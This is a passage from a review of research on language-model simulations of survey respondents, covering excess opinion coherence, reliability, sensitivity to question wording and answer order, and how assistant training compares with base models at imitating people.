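| GPT-6.1-Sol, policy | 4.65 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |
| Two groups of real people | 0.98–1.08 | 0.98–1.09 | 1.00–1.04 | 1.01–1.20 |

Every simulation had too much constraint, meaning that one opinion predicted another too well. A simulated person's view of climate policy predicted their view of veterans' health care far better than a real person's would, and party predicted most opinions too well. Real people's answers to questions from the same area, such as two about taxes, are already related, and the models exaggerated those links less, by a factor of 1.2 to 2.4 in the two surveys that allowed the comparison.

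GPT-6.1-Sol had the worst results, but it answered all 14 questions in one request, so its earlier answers may have influenced its later ones. The two open-weight models answered each question separately and still produced too much constraint.

Other details in the prompt can have the same effect as the party label. Suchecki and Florès simulated 14,000 Europeans without mentioning party. Their prompts gave each person's country, nine facts about their circumstances and their ratings of 21 personal values, such as following rules or caring for nature. These attributes explained 19% of the variance in real people's answers to 15 questions. In the simulated answers, they accounted for variation equal to 62% of the human variance with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with GPT-5-mini, which is 3.2 and 2.4 times as much as in the real answers. Suchecki and Florès call this *over-determination*, because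 the persona determines the simulated answers far more than the real ones.

Noise in people's answers is unlikely to explain the difference, because human reliability on a typical question would have to be as low as about 0.22 to close the gap with GPT-5-mini.

Suchecki and Florès also estimated how many independent patterns the 15 answers contained:

$$\text{effective dimensions} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

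The λs are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between the questions, and each measures how much of the variation lies along one independent direction. For two questions with a correlation of *r*, they are 1 + *r* and 1 − *r*, and the formula gives 2/(1 + *r*²). Two uncorrelated questions therefore have two dimensions, two perfectly correlated questions have one, and two with a correlation of 0.6 have about 1.5. Across all 15 questions, the real people's answers had 9.7 dimensions, Gemini's had 5.0 and GPT-5-mini's 5.3. The models again received each question in a separate request.

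This is probably because the models rely on the persona details that sound most like the question. When the question was whether the government should reduce income differences, a person's rating of equal treatment accounted for 67% of what could be predicted about GPT-5-mini's answers, but only 14% of what could be predicted about people's. Country was the best predictor of people's own answers. If a model bases its answers to many questions on the same few values, those answers will be correlated.

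Leaving out the most influential persona details only partly solves the problem. When the researchers removed the three that mattered most for each question, the persona-driven variation in GPT-5-mini's answers fell by about half. But the model gave the remaining 28 details more weight, and its answers became more uniform, with about 30% less variance overall.

The same fault appears outside politics. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested 37 models on questionnaires that 263 Lithuanian employees had completed about their work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. Each model answered 68 questions as each of 100 of these employees, using 11 facts about the person. The questionnaires have separate scales for related qualities, such as doing one's own tasks well and contributing to the workplace in other ways. By a standard test, 33% of the pairs of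 scales overlapped too much to count as distinct in the real employees' answers, compared with an average of 67% in the models' answers. The researchers suggest that a model may reduce a persona to one general quality, such as "hardworking", and answer everything accordingly.

This excess coherence can produce false discoveries. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested seven possible chains of influence, in which one attitude affects a second, which affects a third. None was statistically significant among the employees, but four were in the combined simulated data. The models answered the whole questionnaire in one request, which could have made their answers more coherent, and the researchers did not repeat these tests with the questions split across several requests. Zhang and Ma found a milder version of the problem in personality tests, where digital twins' answers to individual questions were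 often more closely tied to the underlying trait than people's were.

### Answers that change too much or too little

The studies disagree about whether simulated people are too steady over time.

| Study | Simulated people | Measure | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bang and colleagues | Qwen, after tuning | Answers that cross the midpoint of the scale | 14.9–18.1% | 8.1% |
| Bang and colleagues | Gemma, all but one type of persona | Answers that cross the midpoint of the scale | Below 8.1% | 8.1% |
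| Bang and colleagues | GPT-6.1-Sol, demographic personas | Retest reliability as a multiple of the human figure | 1.38 | 1 |
| Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė | 31 models, 30 personas, 20 runs | Retest reliability | 0.52–0.93 | 0.78 |
| Suchecki and Florès | GPT-5-mini, 1,000 personas, 3 runs | Retest reliability | 0.825 | Not measured |
| Jenke and King | 1,500 Claude personas | Changed answers within one survey | Well below the human rate | 23% |

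Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. Given the same persona prompts, Qwen tends to spread its probability over several answers, while Gemma puts most of it on one, so Qwen's answers change much more often between random draws. In the Lithuanian study, DeepSeek 3.2 had the lowest reliability, at 0.52, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were among the models at 0.93. The median was 0.87, and 23 of the 31 models were at or above the human reference of 0.78.

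The human benchmarks also differ. The 0.78 figure comes from published research because nobody retested the Lithuanian employees. For the General Social Survey, Bang and colleagues used an earlier panel that answered again after two years. People had time to change their minds, which makes the simulations look steadier by comparison. The human rates of 8.1% and 23% are not comparable either. Moving from 5 to 7 on a seven-point scale doesn't count as a change because it doesn't cross the midpoint, whereas any change on a two-option question counts.

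In one case, low reliability came from personas giving too similar answers, not from erratic ones. When Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini's personas about their interest in politics, 92% of repeated answer pairs were identical, yet this question had the lowest reliability of the 15, at 0.645. Nearly nine in ten personas said they were "quite interested", so the few who changed their answer accounted for much of the small variation. Qwen's personas had low reliability and also crossed the midpoint too often, so their instability is not just a product of the reliability formula.

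If researchers mistook noise in the models' answers for opinion change, they would overestimate the number of people who switch sides in ten days by a factor of about two with Qwen, and would conclude with Gemma that almost nobody ever changes their mind.

### Why a higher temperature does not help

If simulated opinions fit together too neatly, raising the temperature looks like an easy remedy. It does weaken the correlations between issues, but mainly because noise weakens any correlation. If the noise in two answers is unrelated, then

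$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{steady}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

where $r_{\text{steady}}$ is the correlation between people's steady positions on the two issues. Suppose this is 0.3 for real people's views on taxes and immigration, and each question has a reliability of 0.8. The observed correlation is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. In a simulation where the steady positions correlate at 0.6, it is 0.48, twice as high. If the developer raises the temperature until reliability falls to 0.4, the observed correlation falls to 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, exactly the human figure. But the simulated people follow the party line as closely as before, and now they also contradict themselves from one day to the next. Averaging each person's answers over many runs would bring the excess constraint back.

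Bang and colleagues found this pattern with Qwen. To measure correlation error, they took the gap between the human and simulated correlations for each of the 91 pairs of questions in the policy survey, then took the square root of the sum of the squared gaps. An error of 1.10 means a typical gap of about 0.12 per pair, and 2.54 means about 0.27. They had already adjusted the simulated answers in the table to match the real totals for each party.

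| Version of the simulation | Correlation error | Reliability as a multiple of the human figure | Correlation between unrelated issues as a multiple of the human figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another group of real people | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Demographic personas | 1.65 | 0.52 | 1.21 |
| With a higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| With an instruction that people hold mixed views | 1.52 | 0.44 | 1.06 |
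| With a life story | 1.46 | 0.43 | 1.02 |
| Demographic personas, made about as reliable as people | 2.54 | 0.94 | 1.66 |
| With a life story, made about as reliable as people | 2.29 | 0.99 | 1.65 |

The higher temperature, the instruction and the life story leave the personas less than half as reliable as people, although all three look like improvements when judged by correlations alone. When the researchers lowered the temperature to restore human reliability, the error rose well above its starting level, because the noise had made it harder to see how closely the personas followed their party.

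Before any adjustment, the instruction to hold mixed views reduced the correlation between unrelated issues by at most about 15%, and it made members of the same party even more alike. Every Gemma persona with this instruction gave the same answer to the General Social Survey question about whether an atheist should be allowed to teach.

Running the same persona repeatedly does not reproduce the missing differences between individuals either. Suchecki and Florès found that GPT-5-mini's repeated answers varied only 12% as much as real people's answers did after accounting for those people's attributes.

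### Giving simulated people lasting exceptions

Bang and colleagues propose adding the missing idiosyncrasy directly. Their method has four steps:

1. The software gives each persona some traits at random and keeps them for every question. It assigns a level of interest in politics (25% high, 35% medium and 40% low) and the importance of six values, such as tradition and security. It also draws personal exceptions to the party line, which become more common as interest falls. Highly interested personas have none. Those with medium interest agree with their party on about half of the issues, and those with low interest on about a fifth. One strong Democrat who rarely follows politics, for example, is "noticeably more conservative" on taxes than people who share his general politics, but noticeably more liberal on regulating banks.
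2. The model reads the persona and a question, and the software records the probability of each possible answer.
3. The software sharpens these probabilities by applying a temperature of 0.15. If the favourite answer had a probability of 40% and its nearest rival 25%, the favourite might rise to about 95%. The persona will then usually repeat its answer.
4. The software adjusts the answers to match known survey totals, either for the whole public or for each party. If 50% of simulated Democrats answer 7 but only 30% of real ones do, each simulated 7 has a 40% chance of becoming a 6. The adjustment keeps the personas in roughly the same order, but it adds some noise because chance decides which answers change.

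The method builds its personas without using any real individual's survey answers. Like Converse, it assumes that less interested people have less connected opinions, but it makes those opinions stable instead of random. The policy survey supports making them stable, if strength of party attachment is a fair guide to political interest. Retest reliability was 0.75 for independents and 0.65 for strong partisans, so the answers of people with weaker party ties were no less stable.

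With Qwen, the new personas had a correlation error of 1.68 in the policy survey. Their reliability was 95% of the human figure, and their correlation between unrelated issues was 1.10 times the human figure. Their answers crossed the midpoint in 7.4% of retests, close to the 8.1% for people. Their correlation error was no better than that of the ordinary demographic personas, so the method is preferable only if stability also matters. When all methods were held to 90% of human reliability, the new personas had the lowest error for both open-weight models in all three surveys. With Qwen in the policy survey, their error was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative. The advantage was least certain for Gemma in the spending survey, where the new personas beat every alternative in only 76% of random half-samples.

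The lasting exceptions account for most of the improvement. Without them, the error in the policy survey rose from 1.68 to 1.85 with Qwen and from 1.84 to 2.36 with Gemma. Replacing all the new traits with hobbies and daily routines raised Qwen's error to 2.10, so longer prompts alone do not help. The evidence for linking exceptions to political interest is less consistent. Removing the link slightly reduced the error in the policy survey, but in the spending survey it lowered the correlation between Qwen's opinions on different issues from 0.91 to 0.58 times the human level.

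The new personas still produce considerable errors. In the policy survey, two groups of real people differed by only 1.10, compared with 1.68 for the new personas with Qwen. Gemma's new personas were much too rigid and crossed the midpoint in 0.4% of retests. GPT-6.1-Sol applied each exception to every question in its area, as if someone who was conservative on one tax question had to be conservative on all of them. When answers were adjusted to party totals, a simple instruction to hold mixed views worked better for that model, with an error of 1.91 compared with 2.22.

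Researchers also have to name every issue in advance. When the prompts gave exceptions for only three of the five areas in the policy survey, Qwen's opinions on the other two were about as over-connected as before. Because the exceptions are random, they can make a simulated public more realistic without making any simulated person more like a particular real one. Tom's simulation could receive a conservative view of immigration only by chance.

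The new personas also react too strongly to the news. In an experiment within the spending survey, some people saw news about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus before rating federal spending. The news moved their ratings of related spending by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Demographic personas' ratings moved by 0.64 with Qwen and 0.45 with Gemma. The new personas' ratings moved less, by 0.39 to 0.48 with Qwen and 0.31 to 0.38 with Gemma. A campaign that tested a message on the new personas would still expect an effect three to five times as large as the one on real people.

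## Reactions to question wording and order

The form of a question can change people's answers even when it adds no information. Survey researchers have documented many such shifts.

| Feature of the question | How people tend to react | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A statement to agree with | They accept a view more often than they would choose it from two options | "Wouldn't you agree that the country is more united now?" wins more support for "united" than a choice between "more united" and "more divided" |
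| Order of the answers | They favour the top of a written list and the end of a spoken one | More people call having children "essential" to a fulfilling life when that option comes first on the page |
| Odd or even scale | Without a middle option, they move to a mild answer more than to an extreme one | Without "kept about as is", people say the military should be "reduced somewhat" or "increased somewhat" |
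| "Don't know" option | Some of those without a view leave the middle option for it | Fewer people say that "about half" of their neighbours share their politics |
| Loaded wording | They respond to a word's associations | Americans like "assistance to the poor" more than "welfare" |
| Order of the questions | They judge the second subject against the first | Bill Clinton looks more honest after a question about Al Gore |

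The last example comes from a 1997 Gallup poll, which Kang (2026) uses to introduce the subject in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*. Clinton's honesty rating was 50% when respondents were asked about him first and 57% when they were asked about him second, while Gore's fell from 68% to 60%. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 points when comparing their ratings from the first question and 3 points when comparing those from the second.

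A faithful simulation of that poll would reproduce both shifts, but it would also give stable answers where people do, for example when a question contains a spelling mistake. A model that gave Clinton 50% in both positions would be too consistent, while a seven-point change caused by a misspelling would be an inconsistency that people don't show.

### The first systematic test

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested for both faults in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* They took opinion questions from Pew's American surveys and wrote a second version of each, for instance by reversing the order of the answers or adding a "don't know" option. They also replaced "not allowed" with "forbidden", because people are less willing to forbid something than to say it should not be allowed. Nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation answered each version 50 times, with no persona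 prompt.

The table counts the models whose average answer moved significantly in the direction known from earlier studies of people, or in the opposite one.

| Change to the question | Human direction | Opposite direction | No significant shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading statement | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Reversed answers | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Middle option added or removed | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| "Don't know" added | 5 | 1 | 3 |
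| "Forbid" in place of "not allow" | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The models' answers shifted as people's do in 22 of the 45 cases, and no model matched people on all five changes. The row for reversed answers is the least certain, because the formula printed in the paper does not clearly isolate a preference for the first option.

All nine models also changed their answers when the questions contained typing errors. Tjuatja and colleagues changed random letters, swapped neighbouring ones ("do you tihnk sicence has made life eaiser") or scrambled the letters inside each word. On the questions used to test for agreement, scrambling moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers about five times as far as the leading statement did, and in the opposite direction. The researchers cited earlier work showing that people can usually read such text without trouble, but they did not test the altered questions on people.

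Two other results matter for anyone hoping to test a questionnaire on simulated people. People who are sure of their opinions react less to wording, but the models showed no consistent link between how certain their answers were and how much those answers changed. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct matched American opinion almost equally well on the original questions, but their answers shifted very differently when the questions were changed. A good match on one wording is therefore poor evidence that a model can predict the effect of changing it.

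The leading statements in this test often began "wouldn't you agree", which makes the meaning of "yes" ambiguous. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) used plainer wording with five newer models. For most questions, the model had to classify a legal text, such as by judging whether a contract clause was valid. In English, GPT-4o rejected the suggested answer 37% of the time when it could choose between two neutral options. That rose to 63% with a yes/no question, 58% when it was asked whether it agreed and 57% when it was asked whether it disagreed. The other four models also became more likely to reject the suggested answer.

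Braun concludes that models favour the word "no" regardless of its meaning. But his counts look more like a tendency to reject whatever answer the question suggests, because in the version about disagreeing, rejecting the suggested answer meant saying "yes". Part of the change may also come from the neutral version, where the suggested answer always came first, which may have made models more likely to choose it. Whether models favour "no" or reject suggestions, they do the opposite of people, whose tendency to agree adds an estimated 10% or so to the "yes" side. The result may not apply to opinion surveys, because these questions had right answers and the German and Polish versions showed no clear pattern.

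### Answers that follow the letter A

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) examined how much of a model's apparent opinion comes from the layout of the options. They gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a census questionnaire on topics such as education, work and health insurance. They recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter, then repeated the questions with the answers in other orders.

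The paper illustrates the method with a question on whether a person has given birth in the past year. With the options "A. Yes" and "B. No", the model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11. Counting only these two answers, the probability of "yes" is 0.82/0.93, or 88%. With "A. No" and "B. Yes", the model gives A 0.80 and B 0.15, so the probability of "yes" is 0.15/0.95, or 16%. A researcher who used only the first layout would conclude that the model represents a population in which nearly everyone gave birth in the past year. The average of the two layouts is 52%, which shows almost no preference between the answers, whereas most Americans answer "no".

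Every model substantially favoured or avoided the letter A, and small models did so most. After the researchers averaged over the answer orders, the base models' answers were close to an even split on every question, whatever the model's size. The instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were still nearer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the American population, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

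### Why a model seems to resemble a group

A model that answers every two-option question 50–50 will match closely divided groups better than others, even if it has learned nothing about any of them. If one group splits 55–45 on a typical question and another splits 85–15, the model will be 5 points away from the first group and 35 from the second.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, in the census data and in three opinion surveys, that the more evenly a group's answers were spread, the more the models seemed to resemble it. This offers a simple explanation for a well-known result. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) had found that base models were most like Americans who were moderate, Protestant or Catholic, or on lower incomes, and that models reflected the views of widowed people and the over-65s poorly. Within their categories,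 the groups that base models most resembled had the most even answers in the surveys, while widowed people and the over-65s had the least even.

A claim that a model resembles some group therefore has to pass two tests. The resemblance must hold when the answer choices are put in random order, and the model's answers must be closer to the group's than an even split across the choices would be. Most of the models failed the second test.

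The main prompts in this study did not describe a person, so the study concerns the views that models express by default. A persona prompt can move answers far from an even split, especially if it names a party, but it does not remove the effect of how the answer options are laid out. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the scale moved the average answer of persona-prompted simulations by about a fifth of the scale's length. The model was Phi-3-mini, whose small size may explain part of this shift.

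### Tests on newer models

Newer models still choose options in particular positions more often, but the position varies. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) put 62 questions from the World Values Survey to nine models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*. All nine chose an option more often when it came last, and Llama-3.1-8B chose it more than 20 times as often. Kang reports that a later version of the study covers 18 models, almost all with the same preference. People favour the last option when they hear a list but the first when they read one, and a prompt is closer to a written list.

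Larger models' answers changed less when the questions were altered. Llama-3.3-70B's answers did not change on half of the questions when the options were reversed. Rewording the whole question usually changed models' answers more than replacing single words with synonyms. The larger models moved towards the centre of the scale when it had a middle option, as people do. People without a view also tend to move to the centre when "don't know" is removed from the options, but no model did so consistently.

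Recent models often put nearly all their probability on one answer, so the finding that answers approach an even split needs more care with them. Kang asked the open-weight Qwen3-4B pairs of yes/no questions in both orders. Its answers were almost certain for 17 of 18 pairs without a persona and 7 of 8 with one, and changing which label stood for "yes" altered several of the results. Averaging can hide this near-certainty. If a model always picks the first of two options, averaging its answers over both orders gives a 50–50 split, which looks like a divided public.

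Question order can also affect models' answers. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), people and four open-weight models judged affordable housing close to home and further away. The estimated effect of distance changed significantly with question order in all four models, by 0.10 to 0.37 on the study's main measure. Among people the change was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero, although the study did not directly test the difference between models and people. In *CAPE* (2025), reordering personality questionnaire items shifted the scores of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B but not those of two GPT models, which were as stable as people.

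In a September 2026 test, *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* had 1,144 Korean personas, played by Gemini, answer a media-use questionnaire several times. The simulated percentages missed the real ones by an average of 16.8 points when the questions were in their usual order and 14.8 points when the order was random. Results for some questions shifted by as much as the average error, but the panel still overestimated the use of generative AI and underestimated the use of short videos.

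### The order of facts in a persona

Simulated respondents' answers can also depend on the form of the persona prompt, a weakness with no counterpart in human surveys. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tested at least 18 models on 30 policy questions that Americans had answered in 2021. The most accurate, Claude 3 Haiku, matched 72% of individual answers and made about a third fewer errors than always predicting the majority view would.

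They then took 200 respondents and shuffled the facts in each persona prompt 100 times without rewording them. Support for a policy varied by 6 to 20 points between the highest and lowest of the 100 runs, and by at least 10 points on 13 of the 30 questions. It varied most for a proposal to permit abortion only after rape or incest or to save the mother's life, from 21% to 41%.

This test used only GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, and the study reports no comparison in which the order stayed the same. Some of the variation must come from the random draw of each answer. If all 200 simulated people had the same 31% chance of supporting the abortion proposal, the total would have a standard deviation of

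$$\sqrt{\frac{0.31 \times 0.69}{200}} \approx 0.033$$

or 3.3 points, from chance alone. That is the most that independent draws could produce, because people with different views are more predictable than this. The observed figure was 4.0 points, so order must have had some effect. The variation exceeds the same ceiling on only four of the 30 questions, however. On the others, order probably contributed as well, but the published figures cannot show how much.

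### What to vary before trusting an answer

The first step is to repeat the identical prompt, which measures the chance variation that Shor and colleagues left out. A researcher can then change one feature at a time and see whether the answers move further than that:

- **The order of the options.** A rating scale needs two orders. Four unordered options have 24, and a random selection will do.
- **The labels.** *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) keeps the numbers on its rating scale in place and reverses their meanings, so that a preference for a particular number cannot pass for an opinion.
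- **The order of the questions**, or whether the model sees them all in one request.
- **The wording**, through paraphrases that mean the same and a few typing errors that people would overlook.
- **The order of the facts in the persona prompt.**
- **The way the model gives its answer.** Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2026), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight methods. Across 32 million simulated answers from ten open-weight models, Ahnert and colleagues found that methods restricting the model to the permitted answers worked best overall, while letting it reason first did not reliably help.

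*QSTN* (2025) describes software that automates several of these checks. Combining them matters because the effects can add up. Rupprecht and colleagues found that paraphrasing a question and reversing its options together disturbed nearly every model's answers more than any single change did. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 picked the option in one position up to 92% of the time, and only averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt removed the bias.

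The variation between versions of a question shows how strong a conclusion the result can support. If a simulated public's support for a tax averages 58% but ranges from 49% to 66% depending on the layout, the simulation does not establish that a majority is in favour. A narrow range shows that the answer is stable but not that it is accurate, so the average still needs to be compared with real answers. Using simulated people to choose between two wordings requires a stricter check of whether the model can predict the results of wording experiments that have already been run with real people and are unlikely to be in its training data.

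## What assistant training does to the imitation of people

Most of the simulated people described so far came from instruction-tuned models, but the base models' answers varied more like people's. GPT-3's political answers varied almost as much as people's, and davinci's guesses about aluminium and Mars varied widely, as people's did. Several research teams now argue that training a model as an assistant makes it worse at imitating anyone else.

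### A mixture of authors

To predict the next word in millions of documents, a base model has to pick up clues about who is writing. Kang and colleagues therefore describe it as a mixture of authors. If $c$ is the conversation so far, $u$ is a possible next message and $z$ is the person writing, including their mood, beliefs and goals, then

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\; p(z \mid c)\; dz$$

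The probability of a message is the average of every possible author's chance of writing it, weighted by how likely each author is given the conversation so far.

Suppose there are only two authors, Ann and Bob, and an AI assistant has just solved a problem for one of them. Ann replies "thx" 90% of the time and Bob 10% of the time. Otherwise they write "Thank you very much." If nothing shows who is writing, each author gets half the weight, and the probability of "thx" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%. If the conversation began with a hurried lower-case message that Ann was four times as likely as Bob to write, her weight rises to 0.8 and the probability of "thx" to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%.

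On this account, assistant training gives nearly all the weight to one polite and helpful author, so the weights depend much less on the conversation. If that author writes like Bob and gets 95% of the weight, the probability of "thx" is only 14%, even after the hurried message.

A mild preference among the people who grade a model's replies can cause a shift this large. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, cite a formula for the ideal result of training a model to earn high grades while staying close to the base model:

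$$p_{\text{assistant}}(u) \propto p_{\text{base}}(u)\; e^{\,r(u)/\beta}$$

Here $r$ is the grade, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose the polite reply gets a grade of 1, "thx" gets 0, and both start with a probability of 50%. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the polite reply becomes $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as "thx", so its probability rises to 88%. With $\beta$ at 0.25, it rises to 98%.

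Under the mixture account, a persona prompt with a few demographic facts fits many authors, so two runs can simulate different people who contradict each other without either answer being a mistake. For researchers who want to simulate one consistent person, Kang and colleagues recommend adding each answer to the prompt before asking the next question, or starting from a long life story that fits few people.

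The formula describes an ideal base model. Real base models learn the mixture imperfectly, and the people who write on the web are not a representative sample of the public.

### Matched models on five sets of conversations

Kang and colleagues compared base models with assistant versions of the same models on five sets of real conversations. One set came from Reddit, two were chats with AI assistants, and two were dialogues about planning a trip or booking restaurants and other services. Each model read the start of a conversation and wrote the next message eight times. The base models continued the text, while the assistant versions were instructed to continue as the user.

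The researchers measured the fit to human text in two main ways. *Perplexity* measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting each word was as uncertain as choosing among ten equally likely ones. For a perfect imitator, people's messages and its own would be equally hard to predict. *MAUVE* compares a collection of simulated messages with a collection of human ones on a scale from 0 to 1, where a score near 1 means that the two are almost indistinguishable. The table gives the results for Reddit, along with an estimate of how many of the eight replies differed in meaning.

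| Model | Perplexity of people's messages | Perplexity of its own messages | MAUVE | Different replies out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 0.97 | 6.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, assistant | 13.4 | 10.4 | 0.90 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 0.97 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, assistant | 32.2 | 2.8 | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 0.96 | 6.3 |
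| Qwen3-14B, assistant | 86.0 | 3.3 | 0.78 | 3.3 |

The full results cover six pairs of models. In every pair and every set of conversations, the base model predicted people's messages better and wrote more varied replies. It also had the higher MAUVE score in 28 of the 30 comparisons.

Base models are not perfect imitators either. In one set of chats with AI assistants, the base models' messages had 1.4 to 2.5 times the perplexity of people's, which suggests that the models write stranger text than people do. Their MAUVE scores on the travel and booking dialogues were only 0.46 to 0.71. Each conversation also had only one real next message, so the study cannot show whether six different replies out of eight is the right amount of variety.

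In one of the travel dialogues, the traveller had a private list of wishes, including outdoor seating because of COVID-19. When the other person opened by asking how they were, the human traveller and the base model both just said they were well, while the assistant version immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. On average, assistant versions expressed 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. Part of this gap comes from the counting method, because assistant versions copied the list's wording, which made their wishes easier to detect.

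Qwen2.5 was an exception on the booking dialogues. Its assistant versions came closer than its base models to the human mix of requests, thanks and other types of message, and had slightly higher MAUVE scores.

### Letting an assistant choose among a base model's replies

Kang and colleagues also tested a *tandem* method, which is meant to keep a base model's variety while filtering out its lapses. The base model writes several candidate messages, and an assistant model checks them against the conversation and the description of the user, then picks one. The assistant model must copy the chosen message exactly, so it cannot rewrite it in its own style.

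When Mistral's base model wrote and Qwen3-14B chose, the Reddit replies had about 5.4 different meanings out of eight, compared with 6.2 for Mistral's base model alone and 3.3 for Qwen3-14B alone. On the booking dialogues, the MAUVE score rose from 0.67 for the base model alone to 0.87 for the two together, and the order of requests, thanks and other types of message was closer to the human pattern than with any single model.

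The gain was inconsistent. When Qwen3-14B's own base model wrote the candidate replies, the MAUVE score on the same dialogues was 0.40, below the 0.71 that the base model scored alone. The tandem replies were also less varied than the base model's in every set of conversations, although the paper's summary reports that the method had the best overall diversity.

### Faults that base models share

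Assistant training cannot fully explain why simulated people know too much. Kang and colleagues concede that base models also struggle to leave out what a described person would not know. Base models make many typical human mistakes, but less often than people do. The text used to train base models includes encyclopedias and textbooks, and a model needs the facts in them to predict what well-informed authors will write. General ability probably matters too, since stronger models were worse than weaker ones at imitating Norwegian fifth-graders.

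Assistant training also doesn't fully explain why simulated personalities are too neat. Kang and colleagues report that simulated people's personality traits correlate with one another more strongly than real people's do, and they attribute this to the training text. To get these correlations right, a model would need many examples of people who write in a certain way and also describe themselves in two particular ways, and such examples are rare.

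Base models are also harder to direct. They sometimes go off topic, and in long conversations they can lose track of what the person wanted. Shapira and colleagues ran into a simple version of this problem when they used base models to predict people's decisions in games. The models put about 90% of their probability on the permitted answers when the prompt ended with an unfinished line of structured data where the decision belonged, but less than 10% with some less structured endings.

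### Choices in experiments and games

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose like people, which is different from writing like them. It used almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "bunkpunk" and "seaplane" and pressed a key to say whether each was an English word. The study measured the probability a model gave to each participant's actual response.

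Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families imitated people better than their further-trained versions in almost every comparison. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for training in step-by-step reasoning. But in the Qwen family, the drop from instruction tuning grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

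Binz and colleagues found that models' favoured answers matched people's responses less often after assistant training. Overconfidence alone does not explain the loss, because being surer of the same answers would not change how often they match. The training must also change which answers the models favour.

Adding facts about a participant, such as age, education, diagnosis or questionnaire scores, barely changed the predictions of either type of model, with effects ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. This is a demanding test for persona prompts because the transcripts also contain the participant's earlier responses, which may be more informative than the added facts.

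Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and its assistant version, on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. In these games, people bargained, negotiated a price, decided whether to trust a seller or chose whether to cooperate. The base model's predictions correlated better with people's decisions in 213 of 235 usable comparisons. When both models received identical prompts, the base model still predicted better about five times as often as the assistant version, so the prompt format does not explain the result.

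The advantage reversed when the players had no history with each other. The assistant version did better in 57 of 71 comparisons on games played only once, and in 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. In the bargaining games, it won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round but lost 82 to 4 in later rounds.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that assistant training moves predictions towards what people are supposed to do. This works for simple one-off choices, where people's behaviour is fairly close to the textbook solution. After a few rounds, people retaliate, return favours and react to reputations, and base models predict this behaviour better. It is still uncertain when assistant training improves predictions, because Binz and colleagues found that it reduced the fit to people's behaviour in every type of experiment they examined. The participants in Shapira and colleagues' main games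 played against language models, usually without knowing it, and might behave differently with human opponents.

### SimBench

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark paper presented at ICLR 2026, reports results more favorable to assistants. The benchmark combines 20 sets of human data from more than 130 countries, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, choices between gambles, general-knowledge questions and ratings of jokes. A model reads a question and a description of a group, then predicts what share of the group chose each answer. One part has 7,167 questions about broad populations, and the other has 6,343 about particular groups, such as people of a certain age or religion.

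The score compares the model's prediction $Q$ and an even split $U$ with the human answers $P$:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. If people split 70–30, an even split is 20 points away. A model that predicts 60–40 is 10 points away and scores 50, while one that predicts 95–5 is 25 points away and scores −25. In practice, the benchmark divides by the average distance from an even split across each data set, because the formula fails when people split evenly.

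Of the 45 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, followed by GPT-4.1 at 34.6 and DeepSeek-R1 at 34.5. The best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9. Ten models scored below 0, which is worse than guessing an even split. The leading models date from early 2025, and current ones may do better.

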